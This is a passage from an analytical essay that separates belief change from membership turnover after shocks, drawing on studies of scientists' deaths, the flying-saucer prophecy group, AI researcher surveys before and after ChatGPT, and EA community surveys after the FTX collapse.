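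For comparison, they looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose senior author was a living scientist of similar eminence and age. For example, the yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz published a paper in *Science* in 1998 and died in 2003. One of that paper's matches was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, who was still alive. They assigned each of the resulting 31,142 control subfields the date of death of the deceased scientist it was matched with.

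In both the subfields that had lost a leading scientist and the controls, the number of new papers peaked about two years before the date of death and then declined, as tends to happen when a topic ages. The subfields that had lost someone declined slightly less than the controls. Without the controls, we would wrongly conclude that the death had set them back.

Azoulay and colleagues also matched the authors of the papers to a roster of American medical-school faculty and to records of government grants. With these linked records, they could tell who had ever written a paper with the dead scientist. Relative to the controls, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. (The dead scientist's own papers do not count in either figure.) Before the death, collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the fall in their output offset less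 than a third of the rise in everyone else's:

$$0.11 \times (-20.7\%) + 0.89 \times 8.6\% \approx +5\%.$$

This is close to the researchers' direct estimate of a 5.2% overall rise, which was small enough to be due to chance. Turnover within the total was substantial. By the same arithmetic, the collaborators' share fell from about 11% to about 8%.

The additional papers came mostly from established scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier work. The number of papers among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%. The newcomers' total output did not increase, so they must have taken time away from other topics.

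The evidence points to a change in who was writing in the subfield after the death. The collaborators published less, and people who brought their ideas from elsewhere published more. Someone comparing the subfield's journals before and after the death might therefore mistake this change for its scientists adopting new ideas. In terms of the four types of people in a shock, many of the newcomers were entrants whom the shock attracted.

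Azoulay and colleagues did not measure beliefs, though, and papers are an imperfect guide to them. Some collaborators may have changed their minds and kept quiet, or written less because they had lost a partner. The study supports the part of Planck's remark about new people arriving. It provides much less evidence on whether opponents can be persuaded, and the researchers note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory.

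It is also unclear what had kept the newcomers out. Very few of the dead scientists had any formal power to exclude them. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on the panels that review government grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% where the scientist was in the more highly cited half, and by about 4%, which could be chance, for the rest. The researchers suspect that outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous figure in that person's own field. They point out that these comparisons between kinds of scientist are only correlations, because the more famous were not made comparable with the less famous by anything like the matching with controls.

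If outsiders do hold back in this way, the views of a field's members are a biased sample of informed opinion even before a shock, because people who disagree with its leading figures may be working on something else. When a leading figure leaves, new entrants could quickly shift the field's average view without anyone changing their mind.

### The flying-saucer group

The best-known study of belief after a setback covered few dates and had no comparison group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife living near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover, along with several paid observers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the committed members kept their faith when nothing happened, and that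 the group, which had shunned publicity, began trying to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance. One member did walk out when the saucer failed to land, and this is one of the anecdotes behind the idea of evaporative cooling.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and with magazines and newspapers of the time. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this.

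The book describes little recruiting before the prophecy failed. It says, for instance, that Charles Laughead, one of Martin's chief followers, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers, and that apparently none of them printed it. Kelly found the announcement in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, and a second letter in the October issue. The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book presents this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of the energy the group was putting into finding converts.

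Some of the recruiting that Kelly cites took place on 18 and 19 December, after a first promised saucer had failed to appear, so a defender of the book could call it a response to disappointment. That defence does not explain the magazine letters or Martin's efforts among local high-school students, which had already led parents to complain and drawn the attention of the police.

The researchers also influenced the group they were observing, so nobody can say what it would have done without them. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he pressed them to admit the failure, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead answered with a speech about having given up too much to doubt, and Riecken took this as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared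 that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message explaining that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood only after Riecken's declaration. Another observer had invented a prophetic dream to get into the group, and Martin took the dream as independent confirmation of her beliefs.

Kelly's account of the aftermath is less conclusive. The group did dissolve, and within a year or so Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly reads this as backing down, but it could equally be a way of keeping the prophecy by reinterpreting it. Kelly also points out that two dozen later volumes of Martin's teachings contain no defense of the prediction. That shows she stopped promoting it and probably that she stopped believing it, though silence is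 weaker evidence about belief than an answer to a direct question.

Part of the original story holds up. Some followers left during the wait, and others accepted the new explanation for a few days. The group had turned most reporters away before, but now telephoned the press. Kelly suggests that members had been too busy preparing for the journey to talk to reporters, and afterwards wanted to answer newspapers that were mocking them. Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in messages from aliens for years, so the most committed members seem to have given up a specific prediction but kept the worldview behind it.

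None of this shows whether individual members changed their minds or the group's average belief shifted because some members left. The researchers did not ask each member the same question before and after 21 December, and nobody knows whether those who left early had been less convinced to begin with. The study is therefore not evidence for evaporative cooling, even if the book's account is accurate. If Kelly is right, the group did not become lastingly more fervent, so it is also no longer the most famous example of the puzzle that evaporative cooling is supposed to solve.

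Other failed prophecies give the puzzle little support. According to Kelly, researchers who observed a Pentecostal group after a failed apocalypse in the early 1960s found no increase in recruiting, and studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruiting suffered. A Baha'i group studied in the 1980s lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. If the members who stayed lost conviction, that is the opposite of what evaporative cooling predicts.

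Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies and often come out stronger. Kelly re-examined five groups Melton had cited as survivors. Two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many of its members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that have disappeared, so a review of known cases tends to exaggerate how often belief outlasts a setback.

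## The launch of ChatGPT and the forecasts of AI researchers

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could write essays and computer code. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, happened to survey AI researchers both before and after the release, using almost identical questions. It surveyed 738 researchers between June and August 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023.

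Most of these researchers do not work on AI safety. They had published at leading AI venues, and only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The safety field recruits from AI researchers, but people don't need an opinion about catastrophe to be AI researchers. Someone who decides that AI is harmless has no reason to stop publishing, so changes in belief are easier to separate from changes in membership here than in the safety field.

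### The forecasts before and after

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the two surveys with one from 2016. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others a similar-sounding question, when machines could fully automate every occupation. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within various fixed numbers of years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

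Everyone was also supposed to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
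| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The date by which AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in about fourteen months. Over those fourteen months, the equivalent date for every job moved 48 years earlier, but more than half of that shift only reversed a rise since 2016. Only 202 of the 2022 respondents answered the question about jobs, and they may simply have been cautious on it.

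Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The count alone is weak evidence of a general change, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 21 times in 32 about 5% of the time, and the tasks are not independent, since each person forecast several of them. For most of the tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, forecasts in the newer survey were later than those made in 2016.

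Sampling error does not explain the large shift in the all-tasks date, though. Grace and colleagues trimmed extreme answers from respondents who named years, compared the averages, and found that the expected wait had shortened by about 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. A little over one year of that change is the time that passed between the surveys.

### Were they different people?

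Neither survey links its respondents to those in the other, so the 13-year difference could in principle come from people changing their minds or from a change in who was sampled. The organisers' recruitment method almost completely rules out one kind of sample change.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023, AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. One of these, the NeurIPS conference, opened two days before the launch of ChatGPT, and its authors had submitted their papers in May. Someone who took up AI research because of ChatGPT could therefore hardly have been invited. People who published in 2022 and then left research could still be reached if their email addresses worked. About 8% of the addresses failed, and some of those probably belonged to people who had changed jobs. Of the four types of people in a shock,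 AI Impacts reached stayers and most leavers, but excluded the entrants whom the shock attracted.

This argument covers only turnover after the launch. The 2022 survey had used a different list, a random half of the researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The later list therefore reflects another year of ordinary turnover and includes four more venues.

The added venues explain little of the change in forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four new venues. The dates by which the two groups gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks differed by a quarter of a year, and the dates for all jobs differed by 6.3 years. About 42% of the people who opened the survey came only from the new venues, so adding them could have moved the overall dates by roughly 0.1 and 2.6 years,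 compared with observed changes of 13 and 48 years.

A similar calculation limits how much geography could have contributed. People who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task about 11 years sooner than everyone else, and they made up 39% of the 2023 respondents who gave both a date and a region. Even if the 2022 survey had included no such people, adding them in 2023 would account for only about four of the 13 years. The 2022 survey did include some, so the true contribution must be smaller.

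The effect of ordinary turnover is harder to check. If newer researchers had much shorter timelines than older ones, replacing one year's authors with the next year's could shift the average. Grace and colleagues found no significant relation between time in the field and the all-tasks forecast, but the comparison included only about 200 people, so it would have missed a moderate difference. Still, many authors publish every year, and newcomers would need very different views to move the group's forecast date by 13 years in one year.

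The average forecast could also have changed because different kinds of researchers replied, even though the response rate was similar in both years (17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023). Suppose half of all AI researchers expect the all-tasks milestone in 15 years and half in 60, and nobody changes their mind. If both groups reply at 17%, the respondents' average is 37.5 years, close to the 2022 figure. To bring it down to 24 years, the 2023 figure, the group with short timelines would have to reply at 24% and the other at 6%. Publicity about ChatGPT would need to have made people with short timelines four times as likely to reply as people with long ones.

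That is possible but seems unlikely, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers also offered $50 for taking part and sent at least four reminders, which gave people with little interest in the subject a reason to answer. They compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023 and found that people in industry, women and highly cited authors were less likely to reply. Most such characteristics had no significant association with people's forecasts. This check shows that the 2023 respondents were fairly representative on the characteristics examined, but testing whether willingness to reply had become more closely tied to beliefs since 2022 would require the same comparison for both years.

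Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. This difference probably did not affect the timeline results much, because in both years about 62% of respondents gave a usable answer to the all-tasks question and about 28% did so for the all-jobs question. It may have affected the results on risk a great deal.

So a change in who responded is a poor explanation for most of the 13-year gap. An outsider could test this further using the anonymised answers that the organisers have published. Lee's trimming method would remove about 12% of the 2022 respondents, either those with the longest timelines or those with the shortest, and show how much of the gap remains. But the method assumes that the launch only discouraged replies, and it may well have attracted some people to the survey while putting others off.

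### Language tasks moved more than games and robots

Hype or self-selection could still have made the respondents more excitable in general, in which case they might have brought all their forecasts forward. If they were responding to what chatbots could now do, forecasts about language should have moved more than forecasts about robots.

Grace and colleagues' figures for individual tasks allow a rough test of this, though they did not frame their results as one. Twelve of the 32 tasks mainly involve language, speech or simple programming, such as transcribing a noisy recording or answering questions with no agreed answer. Among respondents who named years, the forecast dates for these tasks came 2.7 years closer on average. Ten other tasks involve games or robots, such as playing poker or Angry Birds or assembling a LEGO set. Their dates came 1.0 year closer, no more than the time that had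 passed.

The largest change was for writing a bestselling novel or story, at about 6 years, followed by answering undecided factual questions, at 5. Some tasks don't fit the pattern. For example, respondents brought forward their forecast for a robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres by 3.5 years, though running has little to do with what ChatGPT can do. The estimates for single tasks are also imprecise, and sorting tasks into groups after the results are known makes it easier to find a pattern. But the overall difference between the groups is what one would expect if respondents had learned something about language models, and a general change in enthusiasm would not easily produce it.

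Authors from the old and new venues gave nearly the same dates for these language tasks, so the new venues do not explain it either. Ordinary turnover between the two lists might contribute, if more of the 2022 authors already worked on language models.

This comparison is a difference-in-differences between groups of questions instead of groups of people, so it misses any effect common to both groups of tasks. For example, a researcher who concluded from ChatGPT that all of AI would advance faster would also forecast earlier dates for the robotics tasks.

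### ChatGPT shares the credit

The pattern across tasks does not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other language models. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before the second survey, and it may have changed the minds of researchers whom ChatGPT had not impressed. Grace and colleagues call the period an eventful year of broad AI progress and list other events: thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, and governments began to hold hearings and plan regulation. FTX also went bankrupt in November 2022, and the 2022 survey lost money that FTX's charitable fund had been expected to give it, though most of the respondents had no stake in FTX.

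The surveys measured forecasts once before all these events and once after, so no method can determine how much of the 13-year shift in the forecasts each event caused. The surveys can only be used to estimate the effect of the whole period, which began roughly with ChatGPT. Some of the events were reactions to the launch and so arguably part of its effect, but GPT-4 was not, because OpenAI had developed it before releasing ChatGPT.

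ChatGPT also did not surprise everyone equally. OpenAI already sold access to closely related language models, so a researcher who had tried them might have changed their forecast well before November. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra in August 2022, gave a median date of 2040 for AI that would transform the world, ten years earlier than Cotra's previous forecast. A survey of people like Cotra before and after the launch might have shown a smaller change than the survey of AI researchers did, because they had already been paying attention. The 13-year shift in the survey of AI researchers is therefore a poor guide to how far the safety field moved.

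*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats it as an open question whether the shortening of forecasts reflects real updating or a long-standing tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 all-tasks date was 24 years away, which is within that range, but the corresponding dates were about 45 years away in 2016 and 37 in 2022, well outside it. A constant tendency cannot explain this change between similar surveys, though people might have developed the tendency once the subject became fashionable.

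### How much the date depends on the question

The headline year also depends on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date for machines being able to do every task 34 years away, while those who named years put it 17 years away. The organisers had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the wording alone doubled the estimate. The surveys can still be compared, because each used both versions, and even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 figure. But the wording effect means that researchers don't hold 2047 in mind as a forecast and revise it when a new system appears.

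The gap between the forecasts for every task and every job is even bigger. Respondents put the jobs date more than sixty years after the tasks date, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents considered several specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, before answering the jobs question, which may have affected their answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers and recommends combining the two questions. Combining them and averaging respondents' curves in a different way moves the 50% date to 2073. Adamczewski also found that the press had reported the earlier all-tasks date far more widely than the all-jobs date.

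That reanalysis covers only 2023, so it gives no combined figure for the change since 2022. Since the forecasts for both questions moved earlier, a combined date calculated the same way for each year would very likely have moved earlier too, but the size of the shift would depend on choices that have nothing to do with ChatGPT. It is much safer to conclude from these surveys that researchers brought their forecasts forward than to say by how many years.

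### A median that stayed at 5%

The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in both 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT seems to have changed respondents' minds about when advanced AI would arrive, but the steady median does not show for certain that their views of the danger stayed the same.

People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay the same even when many answers change. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. A few more such answers would have raised the median above 5%, quite possibly to 10%. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, and the mean from 14% to 9%. On the face of it, AI researchers became less worried during the year in which the danger of AI became front-page news.

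Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 (76%) answered the question about good and bad outcomes, compared with 97% in 2023. If the others abandoned the survey because they found the whole topic silly, they might have put the risk at zero. Including them at zero would lower the 2022 share who put the risk at 10% or more from 48% to 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure, and the mean from 14% to under 11%. Differences in who answered could then explain all of the apparent fall in the share and most of the fall in the mean. This is the extreme case, since people also abandon surveys for unrelated reasons. But this change in who answered is large enough to matter, unlike those that might affect the timelines.

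Answers to another question suggest that the 2022 sample may have contained more people with strong views. Both surveys presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an AI system may pursue exactly the goal it is given, with results nobody wants. In 2022, 21% of respondents placed this among the most important problems in AI, and 18% thought it unimportant or not a real problem. In 2023, both groups were smaller, at 13% and 14%. The organisers had also changed the order of some questions between the surveys, which could have affected the answers.

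Question wording also affects the estimates. In 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, but people asked directly about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a mean of 16%. The second event is narrower, so its probability should have been lower. The gap of about 7 points is larger than the change between years. It probably arose because people answering the first question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, while those asked directly were led to think about a single frightening possibility.

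Critics have often suspected that people worried about extinction were more likely to answer these surveys and so inflated the 5% figure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method responds well to this objection by noting that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. This makes it unlikely that a few activists produced the figure, but it doesn't show whether people who rarely think in small probabilities mean 5% literally.

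Shorter timelines would not necessarily have raised the risk estimates. Respondents answered the question about outcomes on the assumption that machines would someday outperform humans at everything. Someone who moved their forecast of that day from 2060 to 2047 would have reason to give a higher risk estimate only if they thought the earlier date left too little time to prepare, as many in AI safety do. The much larger population of AI researchers saw the same events without any clear rise in concern. If average concern rose in the safety field after the launch, the most natural explanation is therefore that its members were making this further inference or that its membership had changed.

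### Panels that could have settled it

Linking each person's answers across surveys would make most of these arguments about sampling unnecessary. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) made a small attempt at this before the launch. In late 2019, they wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers.

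Those 49 people put the 50% date for every task at 2062 the first time and at 2076 the second. The separate samples of researchers questioned in 2016 and 2019 barely differed, with dates of 2058 and 2060. The panel suggests that individuals had become noticeably more cautious, a change that the separate samples don't show. But the panel was so small that its 14-year shift could be due to chance, and the new sample in 2019 answered a somewhat easier version of the question, which covered 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than every task.

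Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas those surveyed in 2016 had said 2059. They suggest that advances in language models since 2016 may explain the difference. Researchers seem to have moved this forecast by 25 years in response to technical progress that the public hardly noticed, without changing their forecast for AI that can do almost everything. After ChatGPT, that general forecast moved as well.

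In the summer of 2022, the organisers of the expert survey revived the idea of a panel, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). They contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the same questions as before. This happened to provide a baseline from identified people a few months before ChatGPT launched. However, the summary of the 2022 survey includes no results from this panel, and the published comparison with 2023 uses only the unlinked samples. Many of the 2023 respondents had probably taken an earlier survey too, so the existing data may contain a usable panel if the organisers can still match the names.

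The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had an even better baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June 2022, and forecasting ended on 31 October, thirty days before ChatGPT appeared. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants forecast the chance of various catastrophes, first alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

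Grace and colleagues report the tournament's median probabilities that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, AI experts 3% and general experts on existential risk 4.75%. Months of argument had left most of the disagreement in place. The participants were identified, and they included both people from the safety field and people deeply sceptical of it. They had just spent a summer thinking about this exact question, and their answers cannot have included any reaction to ChatGPT. If the organisers had put the same question to all of them again in January 2023, any change in the results would have come from participants changing their minds.

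There seems to have been no such second round for the whole group. It would have been imperfect, because FTX collapsed in the month between the last forecasts and the launch, and people tired by months of forecasting might not have replied. Everyone would also have heard about ChatGPT, so there would have been no unexposed group, only differences in how much people had used it. Even so, a simple email could have shown whether the views of sceptics and worriers moved closer together after both groups had seen the same system. The institute later set up a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, but too late to measure the effect of this shock.

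### The newcomers

AI Impacts ran its expert survey again in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the announcement, summarises the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no dates or probabilities to add to the table above. It also does not specify whom the organisers invited. In 2022 and 2023 they invited people who had published in the previous year. If they kept to this rule, the 2024 invitations went to people who published in 2023, and the survey was the first that could include anyone who had come to AI research because of ChatGPT.

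Very few people would have entered the field after ChatGPT's launch and published at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Submissions were due by May, less than six months after the launch, and a beginner rarely learns machine learning and gets a paper into a top conference that quickly. The main exceptions would be researchers from neighbouring subjects who switched to language models. A fall in the 2024 forecasts would therefore be almost as hard to attribute to post-launch entrants as the fall in 2023. Entrants could account for a much larger share of any change in later, similar surveys.

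People can join an AI safety organisation much faster than they can publish at a leading conference, so the sampling argument does not apply to these organisations. Rough counts of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of around 40% a year. Two counts three years apart cannot show whether growth began or sped up with the launch of ChatGPT. The field was already expanding, and the later count includes people who joined for other reasons. Attributing growth to the launch would require an interrupted time series of monthly staff numbers or job applications.

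The new arrivals' beliefs are even harder to establish. The 2023 expert survey provides some indirect evidence because it groups AI researchers by experience and by how much they had thought about the subject. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The figure was 54% among those with five or more years in their current field and 48% among those with twenty or more. So newer researchers were somewhat more worried than veterans, though the differences are small.

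Answers differed much more by how much thought people had given the matter. Among those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. As with Field's survey, causation could run in either direction. People who move from ordinary AI research into AI safety will usually come from the group that had thought a lot about these impacts.

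Such a recruit could still be less worried than existing members of the safety field. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the safety leaders at the February 2026 summit gave 25%. The two groups answered different questions more than two years apart, and the researchers who change careers are presumably among the most worried. If they still had lower estimates than existing members, the influx after ChatGPT would have lowered the safety field's average. A rise in that average over the same period would then understate how much existing members had raised their estimates.

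## The FTX collapse as seen by a survey already under way

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, belonged to the EA movement and had promised to give most of his multibillion-dollar fortune to its causes. In 2022 FTX's charitable fund was among the largest sources of money for AI safety. Early that November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not repay them, and it was bankrupt within about ten days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Members of EA lost grants they had been counting on, and many asked why the movement's leaders had trusted Bankman-Fried.

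The EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two, was already open when FTX collapsed. On 31 October, just before the bad news about FTX, *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (Moss and Sleegers, 2022) invited anyone who identified with effective altruism, even loosely, to take part. Moss and Sleegers planned to close the survey on 1 December and later extended it to the end of that month.

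In December the organisers added questions about the collapse. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports the answers. Of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey, 1,012 answered the new questions. Another 300, who had already finished the main survey, answered them through a separate link, for a total of 1,312.

The survey comes close to the unexpected-event design, because the organisers could not have timed the launch to the collapse and hardly anyone in the movement saw it coming. But people chose whether and when to answer. The organisers could not draw a random sample, because nobody has a list of all effective altruists. They also could not reweight the answers, as pollsters do with a census, because nobody knows the movement's true makeup.

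### Satisfaction by date and from memory

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10. Rethink Priorities fitted a smooth curve to the ratings by response date, and the curve fell after the collapse. The average was 7.16 for all respondents and 6.95 for those who answered after the collapse.

The fall between the two periods must be larger than that gap of 0.21, because the overall average includes the later answers. About 80% of people offered the FTX questions in the main survey answered them, so roughly 1,260 people, or 35% of the sample, must have taken the survey in December. If a share $p$ answered after the collapse, the fall was $0.21/(1-p)$, which is about 0.3 points if $p$ is 35% and about 0.4 if $p$ is 50%.

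Average ratings may have fallen during the survey because highly engaged people tended to answer early. In 2022, respondents who were highly engaged with EA gave an average rating of 7.40 and the others 6.84, so a growing share of less engaged respondents would lower the average even if the movement's membership stayed the same.

The change in who was responding probably explains only a small part of the fall in satisfaction. If nobody had changed their mind, a drop of 0.3 points would have required the share of highly engaged people to fall from about 75% of early respondents to about 18% of late ones. Rethink Priorities also found that satisfaction had fallen at every level of engagement.

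That check deals with engagement but not with every reason for answering late. Some people may have taken the survey to express anger about FTX, which would exaggerate the fall. Others may have been too disillusioned to take it, which would hide part of the fall. People offered the FTX questions were neither clearly eager nor clearly reluctant to answer them. About 80% agreed, compared with 83% who had agreed to answer unrelated extra questions before the organisers added the FTX ones. These figures cover only people who had already opened the survey.

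A colleague at Rethink Priorities noted that the fitted curve seemed to slope down slightly even before the collapse. If satisfaction was already falling, part of the later drop would have happened anyway. The colleague suggested describing the crisis as associated with the decline and as a possible cause of it. Sleegers replied that the early slope came mostly from the method. A smooth curve cannot jump, so a sudden fall in November also pulls down the fitted values for the days before it. The slope disappeared when only answers from before 9 November were included. This is reassuring, but those answers cover just nine days, a short time to detect a trend.

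Sleegers was more concerned about who had chosen to answer, and accepted that the design could not establish causation on its own. The argument for a causal reading was that different kinds of evidence agreed. Respondents to the FTX questions also recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. Their current ratings were 0.54 points lower on average, and the median fell from 8 to 7. Because each person gave both ratings, differences between early and late respondents cannot have produced this fall.

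Faulty memory could have distorted the estimate based on recall. Someone upset about a scandal may remember the time before it as happier than it was, or may feel that they had sensed trouble all along. The two estimates are open to different errors, and both show a fall of roughly a third to half a point, so it is fairly safe to say that the collapse made people less satisfied, though the exact size of the effect is much less certain.

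The organisers may also hold better evidence than either estimate. Some of the 300 people who came back through the separate link had probably rated their satisfaction in the main survey before the collapse. If their two sets of answers can be matched, they form a small panel with ratings from before and after the collapse that don't depend on anyone's memory.

The collapse damaged trust in the movement's institutions far more than belief in its ideas. Among those who answered the FTX questions, 58% said the collapse had given them concerns about EA's central organisations and 48% about the leaders of those organisations, but only 25% about EA's principles or philosophy. The 25% would presumably be higher if the survey had included people who had already left. Still, the pattern resembles that of the American Catholics who stopped going to church after a scandal but continued to believe in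 God.

### Pooled and matched answers a year later

The same team surveyed the community again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. They could compare all the new respondents with all those who had answered after the collapse in 2022. They could also compare the answers of matched respondents, people whose answers in the two surveys could be linked.

| | Late 2022, after the collapse | December 2023 | Change (95% interval) |
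|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 6.99 | 6.77 | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.05) |
| Matched respondents | 7.4 | about 7.0 | −0.41 (−0.86 to −0.01) |

(The figure of 6.99 comes from a later analysis than the 6.95 above, and the small difference does not matter here.)

Satisfaction fell almost twice as far among the matched respondents as in the whole sample. Treating the matched people as stayers, the accounting identity shows where the difference comes from:

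$$-0.41 + \underbrace{(6.77 - 6.99)}_{\text{answered only in 2023}} - \underbrace{(6.99 - 7.40)}_{\text{answered only in 2022}} = -0.22.$$

The 6.99 in the middle bracket is the matched group's average in 2023, which happens to equal the whole sample's average in 2022. People who answered only in 2022 were less satisfied than the matched group, so their absence a year later raised the sample's average by 0.41 points. People who answered only in 2023 were also less satisfied than the matched group, and their arrival lowered the sample's average by 0.22 points. Overall, turnover raised the average by 0.19 points, which offset nearly half of the matched group's decline.

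Most of the "leavers" in this calculation had simply not taken a short follow-up survey that 398 people answered, so the result is weak evidence of evaporative cooling, even though it looks like a mild case, with the least satisfied people leaving. The width of the interval around the matched group's 2022 score suggests that only about 90 people could be matched, if their answers varied as much as everyone else's. More than nine in ten of those who had answered after the collapse would then count as having left, and nothing suggests that the movement shrank by nearly that much.

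The "entrants" are just as doubtful a category, because many of those who answered only in 2023 had probably belonged to EA for years. The organisers recruited respondents partly by emailing people who had agreed to be contacted after the 2022 survey, and partly through a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Those recruited by email were more satisfied than those who came through the Forum. The Forum post also advertised a survey about harassment, so it may have attracted readers with complaints.

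The matched group's larger fall might not be entirely real either. If people were more willing to sign up for further surveys when they felt unusually good about EA, their ratings would tend to fall back towards normal a year later, whatever had happened in between.

Even without these problems, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether turnover hid part of the decline, added to it or had no effect. The interval for the matched group runs from almost no change to a fall four times as large as the pooled estimate, and it contains the entire pooled interval. If we treat the two estimates as independent, which is only roughly right because the matched people are in both, the contribution of turnover lies between −0.3 and +0.65 points.

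The follow-up also asked respondents to recall how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse, and their answers complicate the 0.54-point estimate. The matched group remembered a score of 6.9, half a point below the 7.4 they had actually given. Satisfaction had risen by 0.27 points since the collapse when compared with the remembered scores, but had fallen when compared with those recorded at the time.

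The organisers suggest that people asked about the period "shortly after" the collapse may have thought of a later month, when they knew more about the fraud and felt worse. That is plausible, since satisfaction in 2022 fell most some weeks after the collapse. But if recall can be off by half a point over thirteen months, an estimate of 0.54 points that depends on remembering the previous month also deserves some caution.

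The fall over 2023 also cannot be attributed to FTX alone. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for any dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason. Others named the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, cases of harassment, the movement's leadership or its choice of causes.

In the full EA Survey of 2024, average satisfaction was 7.11, close to the 7.16 of 2022 and the 7.26 of 2020. The average could have recovered without anyone feeling better about the collapse, if disappointed members left the sample and new members who had never been disappointed joined it. The number of respondents had fallen from 3,567 to 2,078, and satisfaction ranged from 6.25 among those involved since before 2010 to 7.55 among those who joined in 2024.

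### Whether departures made the community care more about AI

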